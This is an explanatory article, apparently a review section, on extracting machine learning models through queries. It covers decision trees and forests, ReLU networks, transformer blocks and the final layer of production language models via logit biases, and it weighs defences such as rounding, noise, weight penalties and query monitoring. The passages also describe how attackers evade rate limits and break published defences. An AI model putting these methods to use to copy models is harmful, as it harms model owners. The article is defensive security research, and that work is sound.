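Batch normalisation should be the easiest. After training, it subtracts a fixed number from each value and divides by another. If these numbers are 2 and 4, a neuron's input x1 + 2 x2 − 1 becomes ¼ x1 + ½ x2 − ¾, which a neuron with different weights and bias could compute directly. A copy can therefore use the new weights and bias and leave out the normalisation. Coqueret and colleagues report the first extraction of this kind of layer by cryptanalytic methods, though their attack also uses physical measurements. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, is harder because it divides by a number computed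 from the current input, so the result is no longer piecewise linear.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. A ReLU network with residual connections is still piecewise linear. The added path carries signals past inactive neurons, which might give an attacker more equations in deep layers. But a neuron after the block depends on two earlier layers, so the usual layer-by-layer method would need changes. Cross-layer extraction solves for weights on two layers together, and a similar approach might work here.

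Attackers with physical access have had some success with residual networks. Coqueret and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted ResNet-34, a residual image classifier, by disturbing the computer's memory to learn some of the weight bits and then training the rest. Power measurements have worked less well. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, 20,000 recordings were enough for a working copy of VGG-11, which has no residual connections, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. The residual connections may not be the cause, because ResNet-18 is also deeper, with 21 layers compared with 11.

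Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, multiplies values by softmax weights that it computes from the input. The output therefore curves almost everywhere, leaving no linear regions for a kink-based attack to compare. The curvature attacks on transformer feed-forward blocks bypass the attention layers.

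## How are decision trees and forests extracted?

A decision tree runs an input through a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature (one entry of the input) with a threshold or checks the feature's category, and the result determines the next node. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a class label, often with a confidence score, or a number if the tree is a regression tree.

A random forest consists of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data and features, and returns their average or majority vote. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the sum so far.

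Decision trees and forests are piecewise constant, like networks with Step activations. Each leaf of a tree covers an axis-aligned box in which the output is constant, so an attacker has no slopes to measure. But each side of a box is set by one threshold on one input feature, whereas a ReLU neuron's critical hyperplane can have a different weight for every feature.

### Finding a threshold

Take a tree on the unit square with two splits:

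- if x1 ≤ 0.3, the label is A
- if x1 > 0.3 and x2 ≤ 0.6, the label is B
- if x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.6, the label is A

The inputs (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) have different labels. A binary search between them uses ten label queries to locate the x1 threshold, 0.3, to within about 0.001. Ten more queries along the line x1 = 0.8 locate the x2 threshold, 0.6, with the same precision.

With many features, the attacker must also find which one matters. The attacker can start with two inputs that have different labels and query mixtures that take the first part of their features from one input and the rest from the other. With 784 features, the attacker needs about ten such queries to find a feature that changes the label, and about ten more to locate its threshold.

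The difficulty is knowing where to search. If both ends of an interval have the label A, a leaf with the label B may still lie between them, and a constant output does not indicate whether another leaf is near.

Suppose a tree has 20 yes-or-no features and returns A for exactly one combination of answers and B for all others. The tree needs only 20 internal nodes and 21 leaves, but each query that returns B rules out only one of the 2^20 combinations. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore need about a million queries to find the leaf for A. A copy that always returns B is wrong on only that one combination, so the attacker may not need to find it.

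### Many trees, one function

The example tree tests x1 first. Another tree could test x2 first, return A if x2 > 0.6, and otherwise return A or B depending on whether x1 exceeds 0.3. The two trees give the same label for every input, so no ordinary label query can show which one the owner stored.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent. They point out that equivalent trees can produce different feature importance rankings and behave differently when a value is missing. For example, if x2 is 0.8 and x1 is unknown, the tree that tests x2 first can still return A, but the original tree can't, because its first node tests x1.

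*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a polynomial-time test for whether two known trees are equivalent. The test compares every path in one tree with every path in the other. The trees differ if some input satisfies the conditions of two paths, one from each tree, that end in different labels. For two trees with 200 leaves each, this takes at most 40,000 comparisons. A researcher with access to the original tree can therefore check a copy on all inputs rather than a random sample.

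### Scores as names for leaves

In 2016, the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned precise confidence scores along with labels. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used these scores to identify leaves. A leaf's score depends on how many training examples the tree labelled correctly there, so many leaves have a unique combination of label and score.

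Leaf identifiers remove the main difficulty of label queries, which is that a line segment between two points with the same label can pass through another leaf undetected. Each leaf is a box, so if both ends of a segment have the same identifier, the whole segment is in that leaf.

Suppose the three leaves of the example tree return A with score 0.95, B with score 0.90 and A with score 0.80. The path-finding attack might start at (0.8, 0.8), where the tree returns A with score 0.80. Lowering x1 to 0 keeps the label A but changes the score to 0.95, so there must be a threshold in between, which bisection finds at 0.3. Lowering x2 to 0 instead changes the label to B, and bisection finds that threshold at 0.6. The starting leaf is therefore the box where x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.6. The attacker repeats the procedure from a point in each new leaf until no new leaves are found.

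For the tree with 20 yes-or-no features, changing one feature at a time from each of the 21 leaves takes about 420 queries instead of a million, provided every leaf has its own identifier. In general, for a tree with m leaves and d numeric features ranging from 0 to b, the number of queries grows at most as

m² d log2(b/ε)

where ε is the precision of the thresholds.

If two leaves share an identifier, the attack can miss a split between them. Tramèr and colleagues partly solve this by checking whether an input that returns a known identifier also satisfies the conditions already recorded for that leaf. If it doesn't, the attacker has found a different leaf.

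An attacker can also use incomplete queries, which leave some features blank. BigML's trees stopped at the first node that needed a missing feature and returned that node's label and score, so an empty query returned those of the root. The attacker fills in one feature at a time until the answer changes, which identifies the feature the root tests, and then works down the tree in the same way. Because incomplete queries reveal the order of the tests, they can also distinguish predictively equivalent trees.

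Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. They downloaded the trees and simulated the service's answers. The table shows six of the trees, with agreement measured on data similar to the training data.

| Tree predicts | Leaves | Different identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
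| US state from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Steak preference | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Whether an email is important | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.1% | 4,081 | 99.8% |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Credit risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |

When every leaf had its own identifier, both versions copied the tree perfectly. The copy of the spam tree made with complete inputs matched the original on 100.00% of uniformly random inputs but on only 87.2% of realistic ones, probably because real emails fall in a small part of the input space.

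To test the attack on the live service, they trained a credit-risk tree in one BigML account and attacked it from another. Both versions of the attack recovered the exact conditions on every path. The faster one took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for answers. At BigML's minimum prices, that many queries cost about $0.12 to $6. On Amazon's service, which used logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features turned into a probability), they copied four models with 278 to 1,485 queries each.

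The attack on classification trees depends on precise scores, and rounding the scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened it on four of the six trees. Regression trees were unaffected because their numeric outputs already identify the leaves.

### Labels without identifiers

Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attack on trees that return only labels. In *TrEEStealer* (2026), Sander, Rabich and colleagues later ran it on eight such trees, trained with BigML's default settings. The copies matched between 54% and 95% of the originals' labels.

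Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) instead trained a copy on carefully chosen queries in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. For each randomly generated input, the attacker compares the current copy with the best alternative model that gives this input a different label. If the two fit the labels collected so far about equally well, the attacker queries the input. If the current copy fits much better, the attacker queries the input only with a small probability p, and gives the answer a weight of 1/p to make up for similar inputs that were skipped.

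| Data | Queries, path finding | Queries, labels only | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income survey | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak preference | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris flowers | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

On the two largest tasks, the label-only attack took about 13 times as many queries as path finding. These accuracies show that the copies were useful, but not that they matched the originals. If both steak trees were tested on the same examples, they must have disagreed on at least 21% of them, because the copy's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher.

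### What theory guarantees for label queries

Learning theorists studied label queries on trees, which they called membership queries, long before prediction services existed. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) traces this history. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler gave an algorithm that learns a tree of size s over n yes-or-no features from random examples, in time that grows as n^(log s). Kushilevitz and Mansour reduced this to polynomial time in 1993 by letting the learner choose the inputs.

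Their method writes the tree's function as a weighted sum of products of features. With "no" as 1 and "yes" as −1, for example, a tree that returns −1 only if both answers are "yes" computes

½ + ½ s1 + ½ s2 − ½ s1 s2

The learner can estimate a product's coefficient by multiplying each label by the product and averaging over many random queries. Since n features have 2^n products, estimating every coefficient this way would take too long. Kushilevitz and Mansour instead divide the products into groups, use pairs of queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, and discard groups whose sum is negligible. A small tree has few large coefficients, so few groups remain.

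Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the copy is wrong on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε. This is consistent with the example of the hidden leaf, because finding that leaf requires an ε below one in a million.

To recover the function exactly, the number of queries has to grow exponentially with the tree's depth d in the worst case. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a bound for the randomised version of the method by Kushilevitz and Mansour that grows as 2^(6d) n. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, reduced this to roughly

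2^(2d) + 2^d log n

leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term. That term is about 1,000 at depth 5 and a trillion at depth 20. The hidden leaf shows that any label-only method needs about 2^d queries on some trees, so better algorithms can reduce the exponent but not remove it.

Some algorithms in this field also use equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete tree and receives an input on which it is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no prediction service that answered such queries, but the learner can instead ask for the labels of random inputs. If two trees of depth d on yes-or-no features differ on some input, they differ on at least a 1/4^d fraction of all inputs, because the two paths that input follows fix at most 2d features. A learner that tests well over 4^d random inputs will therefore almost certainly find a difference if there is one.

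### Counterfactual explanations

Some services give counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have approved a smaller loan. An optimal counterfactual explanation is the nearest input with a different label. For a tree, it gives the attacker an exact split threshold.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, built the Tree Reconstruction Attack on such explanations. They assume that the attacker can choose any box in the input space and request the nearest counterfactual inside it. The attack starts with the whole input space and repeats these steps:

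1. Query the centre of a box for its label and nearest counterfactual.
2. If there is a counterfactual, cut the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and add the resulting boxes to the list.
3. If there is none, every input in the box has the same label, so record the box as a leaf.

In the example tree, the centre of the square is (0.5, 0.5), with label B. The nearest input with label A is just above (0.5, 0.6), so the attacker cuts the square at x2 = 0.6. The upper box has no counterfactual and becomes a leaf for A. In the lower box, the centre (0.5, 0.3) has its nearest counterfactual at (0.3, 0.3). The cut at x1 = 0.3 leaves two boxes without counterfactuals, one for each label. The attacker has now recovered the function with exact thresholds in five queries, and the three that returned no counterfactual prove that no leaf is missing. But the copy tests x2 first, so it is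 the equivalent tree described earlier and not the one the owner stored.

A single counterfactual query on any input labelled B also reveals the hidden leaf, because the nearest counterfactual is always the one combination labelled A.

The order of the cuts can increase the number of queries the attack needs. Suppose the upper-right leaf of the example returned a third label, C. The attack would still start by cutting at x2 = 0.6, but both halves would then need a cut at x1 = 0.3, for a total of seven queries. An attacker who knew to cut at x1 = 0.3 first would need only five.

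For a tree with s_i different thresholds on feature i and n thresholds in total, the worst-case number of queries is

2 (s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1) … (s_m + 1) − 1

Khouna and colleagues compare this with the 2n + 1 queries that an attacker who already knew the tree would need to confirm it. The competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio between the two. It is 7/5 for one threshold on each of two features. With one threshold on each of 20 features, the attack could need about 2.1 million queries instead of 41, a ratio of about 51,000. They prove that no attack that keeps cutting boxes at counterfactuals can guarantee a better ratio, whichever point in each box it queries. The proof doesn't rule out a better ratio for other kinds of attack.

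The paper also gives a simpler bound that grows as the product of the s_i but leaves out a factor that can be very large. In the 20-feature case, this product is 1.

### How the attack performed

Khouna and colleagues tested their attack on single trees trained on data about income, credit, student performance and criminal reoffending. It usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. The difference was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with the most features (41 and 43).

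The comparison reflects the kind of answer each algorithm received as well as the algorithms themselves. Path finding received leaf identifiers and had to find each threshold by bisection. At the precision of 10^−5 used in these tests, bisection takes about 17 queries for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, whereas one counterfactual contains the exact value.

Two earlier attacks, CF and DualCF, also use counterfactuals, but only as extra examples for training a copy. For any fixed number of queries, their copies agreed with the original less than the new attack's copies did, and they give no proof that a copy is exact. They don't use the fact that an optimal counterfactual is the nearest one, and they usually worked better with approximate counterfactuals, perhaps because those were more varied.

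The same method works on forests, because a single tree can represent any forest's combined function. Khouna and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, the reoffending data, and copied every forest exactly:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes, average | Queries, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

CF and DualCF used 3,000 queries on each forest and reached between 98% and 100% agreement.

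The number of queries grew slowly, roughly as the 0.38 power of the number of nodes. But the COMPAS data has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so thousands of nodes divide up a small space and many are redundant. If each counterfactual changed one feature, 130 queries correspond to a copy with only about 65 leaves.

Other forests don't simplify like this. For example, a forest might take a majority vote of 21 trees, each with a single split on its own yes-or-no feature. A single tree that reproduces this forest must test features until 11 votes match, which requires at least 705,432 leaves. The Tree Reconstruction Attack would have to confirm each leaf separately. If the forest returned the share of votes as a score, an attacker who knew that every tree had one split could copy it with 22 queries, by changing one feature at a time. The theory also covers boosted ensembles, but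 the experiments tested only single trees and random forests.

The attack also needs an unusual service, one that lets users limit the range of every feature, finds the true nearest counterfactual, and correctly reports when none exists. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the model answered these queries.

### Watching the branches

An attacker who controls the computer running a tree can observe more than the tree's answers. Sander and colleagues attacked trees inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to hide a program from the machine's operator. By monitoring the processor, they could see whether each node sent an input left or right. They copied ten trees, using 55 to 20,632 queries for each, and every copy made the same predictions as the original on the test data. They also recovered the order of the nodes, which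 an attacker can't learn from the predicted labels alone. They expect the method to recover the splits of individual trees in a forest, but they haven't tested it there and would have to estimate the leaf labels. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes a related attack that induces hardware faults while the tree is running.

### Trees and ReLU networks compared

| Answer | From a tree | From a ReLU network |
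|---|---|---|
| Label | thresholds where the label changes | points on the decision boundary, whose bends reveal hidden weights |
| Score | an identifier for the leaf, if no other leaf shares it | the slope in each region, which jumps at critical hyperplanes |
| Gradient | nothing, because it is zero inside every leaf | a neuron's signature, from one subtraction |
| Nearest counterfactual | an exact threshold, or proof that a box has only one label | a boundary point and usually the normal there |

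Labels reveal a tree's threshold more easily than a network's weights, but they help less in finding the next threshold. Unlike the bends in a network's boundary, the corners in a tree's boundary show only where two thresholds meet. Splits elsewhere in the tree don't affect the boundary.

Counterfactuals could also reduce the number of queries needed to extract networks. The shortest path from an input to a flat piece of the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so the direction from an input to its nearest counterfactual is usually the boundary's normal. In the ReLU network g from the earlier sections, the nearest input with label B lies in the direction (1, −1, −1) from (0, ¼, 1). This is a multiple of (−1, 1, 1), the normal where only neurons 2 and 3 are active. With 784 inputs, one counterfactual could replace the 783 searches that an attacker with only labels needs to measure a normal.

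## Are deployed models at risk, and what defends them?

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree through BigML's live service, but none of the attacks on neural networks described so far targeted a live service. Most relied on conditions that a service would not offer. The attacker could submit any real numbers, make millions or billions of queries, and often read answers computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

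Attackers usually also know the architecture, which is probably the easiest condition to meet. Many owners publish it, and Liu and colleagues showed that recovered weights can reveal a convolutional network's design.

### Valid inputs and query budgets

An image service usually accepts 256 brightness levels per pixel, so the smallest change to a pixel is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) reports that the 2020 attack takes much smaller steps around a critical point, of about 10^−5 and 10^−6. Longer steps are more likely to cross a second neuron's hyperplane. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts such crossings in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. None of about 300,000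 probes with a step size of 10^−4 crossed more than one first-layer hyperplane, but 3.4% of those with a step size of 10^−3 did.

An attacker can still change many pixels at once, and some combinations of changes will produce an input very close to a hyperplane. It is unclear how many weights an attacker could recover using only valid images, because the attacks assume that any input can be chosen. Text is more restrictive, since users can submit only tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed list.

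The number of queries is a more obvious obstacle. The table is for a hypothetical service that answers 1,000 queries per second and charges $0.0001 per query.

| Network and answers | Queries | Queries per parameter | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1, raw output | 3 million | 30 | 50 minutes | $300 |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers of 8 neurons, raw outputs | 930 million | 37,000 | 11 days | $93,000 |
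| Digits, four layers of 16 neurons, labels | 5.3 billion | 390,000 | 61 days | $530,000 |
| Digits, six layers of 16 neurons, labels | 106 billion | 7.5 million | 3.4 years | $10.6 million |

An owner could train networks this small for far less than the last three attacks would cost. Someone who has the model on their own device pays no query fees but still needs time to run the attack.

### Does low precision protect a model?

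Qaiss and colleagues ruled out query attacks on their 16-bit image networks partly because of the low precision. They also noted that the polynomial-time attacks target relatively small or simple ReLU networks, whereas theirs are larger, convolutional and don't steadily narrow. Newer attacks on convolutional networks weaken this second reason.

Rounding hides small changes in the output, and it can also make two slightly different weights give the same result. Qaiss and colleagues found that replacing a weight with the next representable number left its product with the input unchanged for about a quarter of inputs. This makes the exact weights harder to recover, but an attacker doesn't need them to build a working copy.

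Rounding a network's stored weights while keeping its arithmetic at full precision leaves the network piecewise linear, so its kinks remain measurable. When Noman and colleagues tested this, the 2020 attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and failed only with 8-bit ones.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes an attack that recovered a complete transformer block, including attention, normalisation, residual connections and a feed-forward network, without using tiny steps. When the input is a single token, attention has no other tokens to average over, so it acts as a fixed matrix. An attacker who knows this matrix can calculate the feed-forward network's input and work out its output from the block's output.

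Shi and Fu measured the curvature of gated feed-forward networks with second differences, which magnify rounding errors because they divide by the square of the step size. Zheng and colleagues instead fit a wider network to responses at widely spaced inputs and calculate the curvature from that network's formula. They then recover the individual attention heads and adjust all the parameters together.

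Their largest block had 1,049,088 parameters, and the attack on it took less than half a query per parameter, though each answer contained 256 numbers. On inputs not used in the attack, the copies' relative errors were at most 5.5 × 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.1% in standard 16-bit arithmetic and 0.8% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits.

Low precision alone is therefore a weak defence, at least for this kind of block. But Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks, and their attacker knew the dimensions, submitted arbitrary vectors in place of tokens and read the block's output directly. A language model's users can't query one of its dozens of blocks in this way.

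A million parameters is also small by commercial standards. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 11 million, and the 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 167,000 times as many as the largest block. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to extract, since a wide network with one hidden layer can be easier to extract than a much smaller deep one.

### The final layer of a production language model

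Attackers have recovered one layer of much larger commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack on the final layer, which multiplies a vector h of d hidden values by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits h1, h2 and h1 + h2. In every answer, the third logit is then the sum of the other two. In a real model, an attacker collects more than d logit vectors and counts the independent directions among them, which gives d. These directions also determine W, up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix. The attack doesn't depend on kinks or on the depth of the rest of the model.

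Production services did not return all the logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen logits. OpenAI's interface accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens. If an attacker adds the same large bias to several tokens, they become the most likely ones and the service returns their log-probabilities. The differences between these log-probabilities equal the differences between the original logits. The attacker can repeat this with other tokens, keeping one token in every query as a reference, to recover all the logits up to a shared constant.

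The attack recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Hiding the log-probabilities would not be enough to prevent it if users could still set biases. An attacker could raise one token's bias until the model output that token, and the bias needed would reveal the difference between two logits.

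### Labels, rounding and noise

Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2020 that providers could return only labels, add noise or detect attacks. Label-only attacks have since shown that extraction is still possible when providers withhold scores. However, it takes many more queries, as the table of query budgets shows, and the complete attacks on trained fully connected networks have succeeded only on small ones.

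Rounding removes only part of the score, so an attacker can still estimate a slope by taking larger steps within a linear region. Suppose a service rounds g, the running example, to two decimal places. At (0, 1, 0), a step of 0.00001 along the first axis changes g by 0.00002, so the rounded answer stays at 2.00. Steps of 0.3 in each direction along that axis stay inside the same linear region and give 1.40 and 2.60. Rounding changes the difference between these answers by at most 0.01, so the attacker can measure the slope, 2, to within 1%.

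Noman and colleagues built an attack that uses this principle. It lengthens each step until the output has changed by many rounding units, then checks that the step hasn't crossed a kink. The table shows how many runs succeeded. The older attack ran on three small architectures, one of which has two hidden layers. The new attack ran on the other two, which have a single hidden layer.

| Rounding unit | Average relative error for users | 2020 attack | Long-step attack |
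|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−63 (almost none) | not reported | 8 of 9 | not tested |
| 2^−31 | 10^−10 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 2^−17 | not reported | not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 2^−15 | 5 × 10^−6 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 2^−7 | 10^−3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The test for success was lenient: a long-step copy passed if its average error was no more than half the average size of the output. The best copies had errors of about 10^−4, far larger than those of the 2020 attack without rounding. Coarser rounding requires longer steps, which eventually become too long to fit inside a linear region.

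Noman and colleagues call a unit of 2^−7 safe, but in a single preliminary run they did on a network with two hidden layers, the attack still produced a copy with 11% error at that setting. Their largest network had only about 3,300 parameters.

An attacker could also get around rounding by adapting label-only methods. A rounded output jumps wherever the exact output crosses a known value, and the attacker could follow the surfaces where it jumps as they would a decision boundary. Rounded scores give the attacker many more of these surfaces than labels, which change only at the boundaries between classes. Rounding is more effective against attacks on trees, because they use the scores to identify leaves. For models such as logistic regression, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened their equation-solving attack, but the attack still did far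 better than retraining on labels.

Adding random noise to a model's outputs mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. If the noise averages to zero, repeating a query 10,000 times and averaging the answers reduces the noise's typical size by a factor of 100. A provider can return the same noisy answer each time, but the attacker can query many nearby points in the same linear region and fit a plane through the answers. Noise that leaves the top label unchanged has no effect on a label-only attack. If the noise changes labels near a decision boundary, the attacker can repeat queries there and take a majority vote, while ordinary users get less reliable answers.

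### Training neurons to resemble one another

A team at North Carolina State University tried to build the protection into the weights. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, reasoned that if neurons switch together, an attacker can't measure one at a time. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

The sum covers chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer, w_i is the weight vector of neuron i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The owner can penalise only some pairs, or only the first layer, since attackers must extract that layer before they can extract the others. The trained network runs as fast as it would without the penalty.

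Kurian and Aysu tested 13 ReLU networks with 784 inputs and two, three or eight hidden layers of 8 to 128 neurons. They trained six on random data and seven on handwritten digits. The digit classifiers were 70% to 91% accurate without the penalty, which changed their accuracy by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. Extraction took between 14 minutes and 4 hours without the defence, and did not succeed within the 48-hour limit with it. The parameter counts they report cover only the first hidden layer, so the extraction times probably do too.

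Kurian and Aysu also estimated an attacker's chance of success as the probability that a random input falls between two neurons' hyperplanes, where one neuron is active and the other isn't. For one digit classifier, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. But attackers search for kinks rather than choosing critical points at random, and they can search between two close hyperplanes. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security and that the attack still takes polynomial time.

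Their explanation starts from two identical neurons, but identical neurons give no protection:

c1 ReLU(t) + c2 ReLU(t) = (c1 + c2) ReLU(t)

Unless the two output weights cancel, second differences still give the right signature, and one neuron can replace both in the copy. If the neurons are only similar, small steps can usually separate them. For example, suppose g had another neuron with input x1 + 2.01 x2 − 1. At (−1, 1, 1), neuron 1's input is zero and the new neuron's is 0.01, so a step shorter than 0.01 along the first axis switches only neuron 1.

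Wu and colleagues confirmed this on six of the protected digit classifiers. Around the critical points they found, no probe with steps of 10^−4.5 or less crossed two first-layer hyperplanes. The defence had instead disrupted the sorting of signatures. With 784 inputs, the 2020 code matches two signatures if about ten of their rescaled weights agree, however much the rest differ. In the network with 64 neurons per layer, this rule produced 50,074 false links and joined all 64 first-layer neurons into one group.

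Wu and colleagues instead compare all the weights. Given two signatures, the attacker finds the scale factor that brings them closest together, then checks the remaining difference across every shared weight and the bias. The signatures (1, 2, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6, 18) agree in three weights after rescaling but clearly fail this test. With the new rule, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks, compared with none before, with a largest relative error of 2^−22.27. They did not extract the signs or the later layers, so the defence may still make those steps harder.

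Neither paper tested label-only attacks against the defence. The rank test that groups dual points uses every direction in the dual space, so it should not make the same sorting error. Faster tests that compare approximate signatures might be less reliable when neurons are similar.

### Watching the queries

Extraction queries look unusual because many lie along straight lines or differ by tiny amounts, and few resemble real photographs or digits. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with query audits or rate limits, because their long-step attack needs many queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, the attack that needs the fewest queries in the table of query budgets would take 300 days with one account or three days with 100. The label-only attack on four layers would take 530 days even with 1,000 accounts.

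Label-only attacks therefore don't defeat monitoring the way they defeat hiding scores. Their repeated searches near the decision boundary could make them easier to spot. But an attacker can spread queries across accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, and none of these studies measured how well a monitor would work.

Monitoring also requires the owner to see the queries. An owner can't see queries to a model in an offline camera or car, and a provider can't read them under secure inference, which uses cryptography to keep the user's input private. Carlini and colleagues note that secure inference doesn't hide what the answers reveal about the model, so their attack applies there too.

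### Is the threat theoretical?

Security Boulevard's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024) called the 2023 sign-recovery attack "much more theoretical than practical". Aysu takes the opposite view in AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, arguing that attacks are already happening and that adding a defence after extraction is too late. The announcement gives no example of such an attack. It also mentions ChatGPT as the kind of system that needs protection, although Kurian and Aysu's paper notes that these attacks had not yet worked on large language models.

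For large models behind a monitored service, the evidence still favours the sceptical view, except for linear parts such as the final layer. Aysu's argument is stronger for small models on devices, where the owner can't limit queries or take back a stolen copy. But protecting a model before release helps only if the defence lasts. Kurian and Aysu presented their defence in December 2025, and by November 2026 Wu and colleagues had broken its first-layer protection without needing to change the protected networks.
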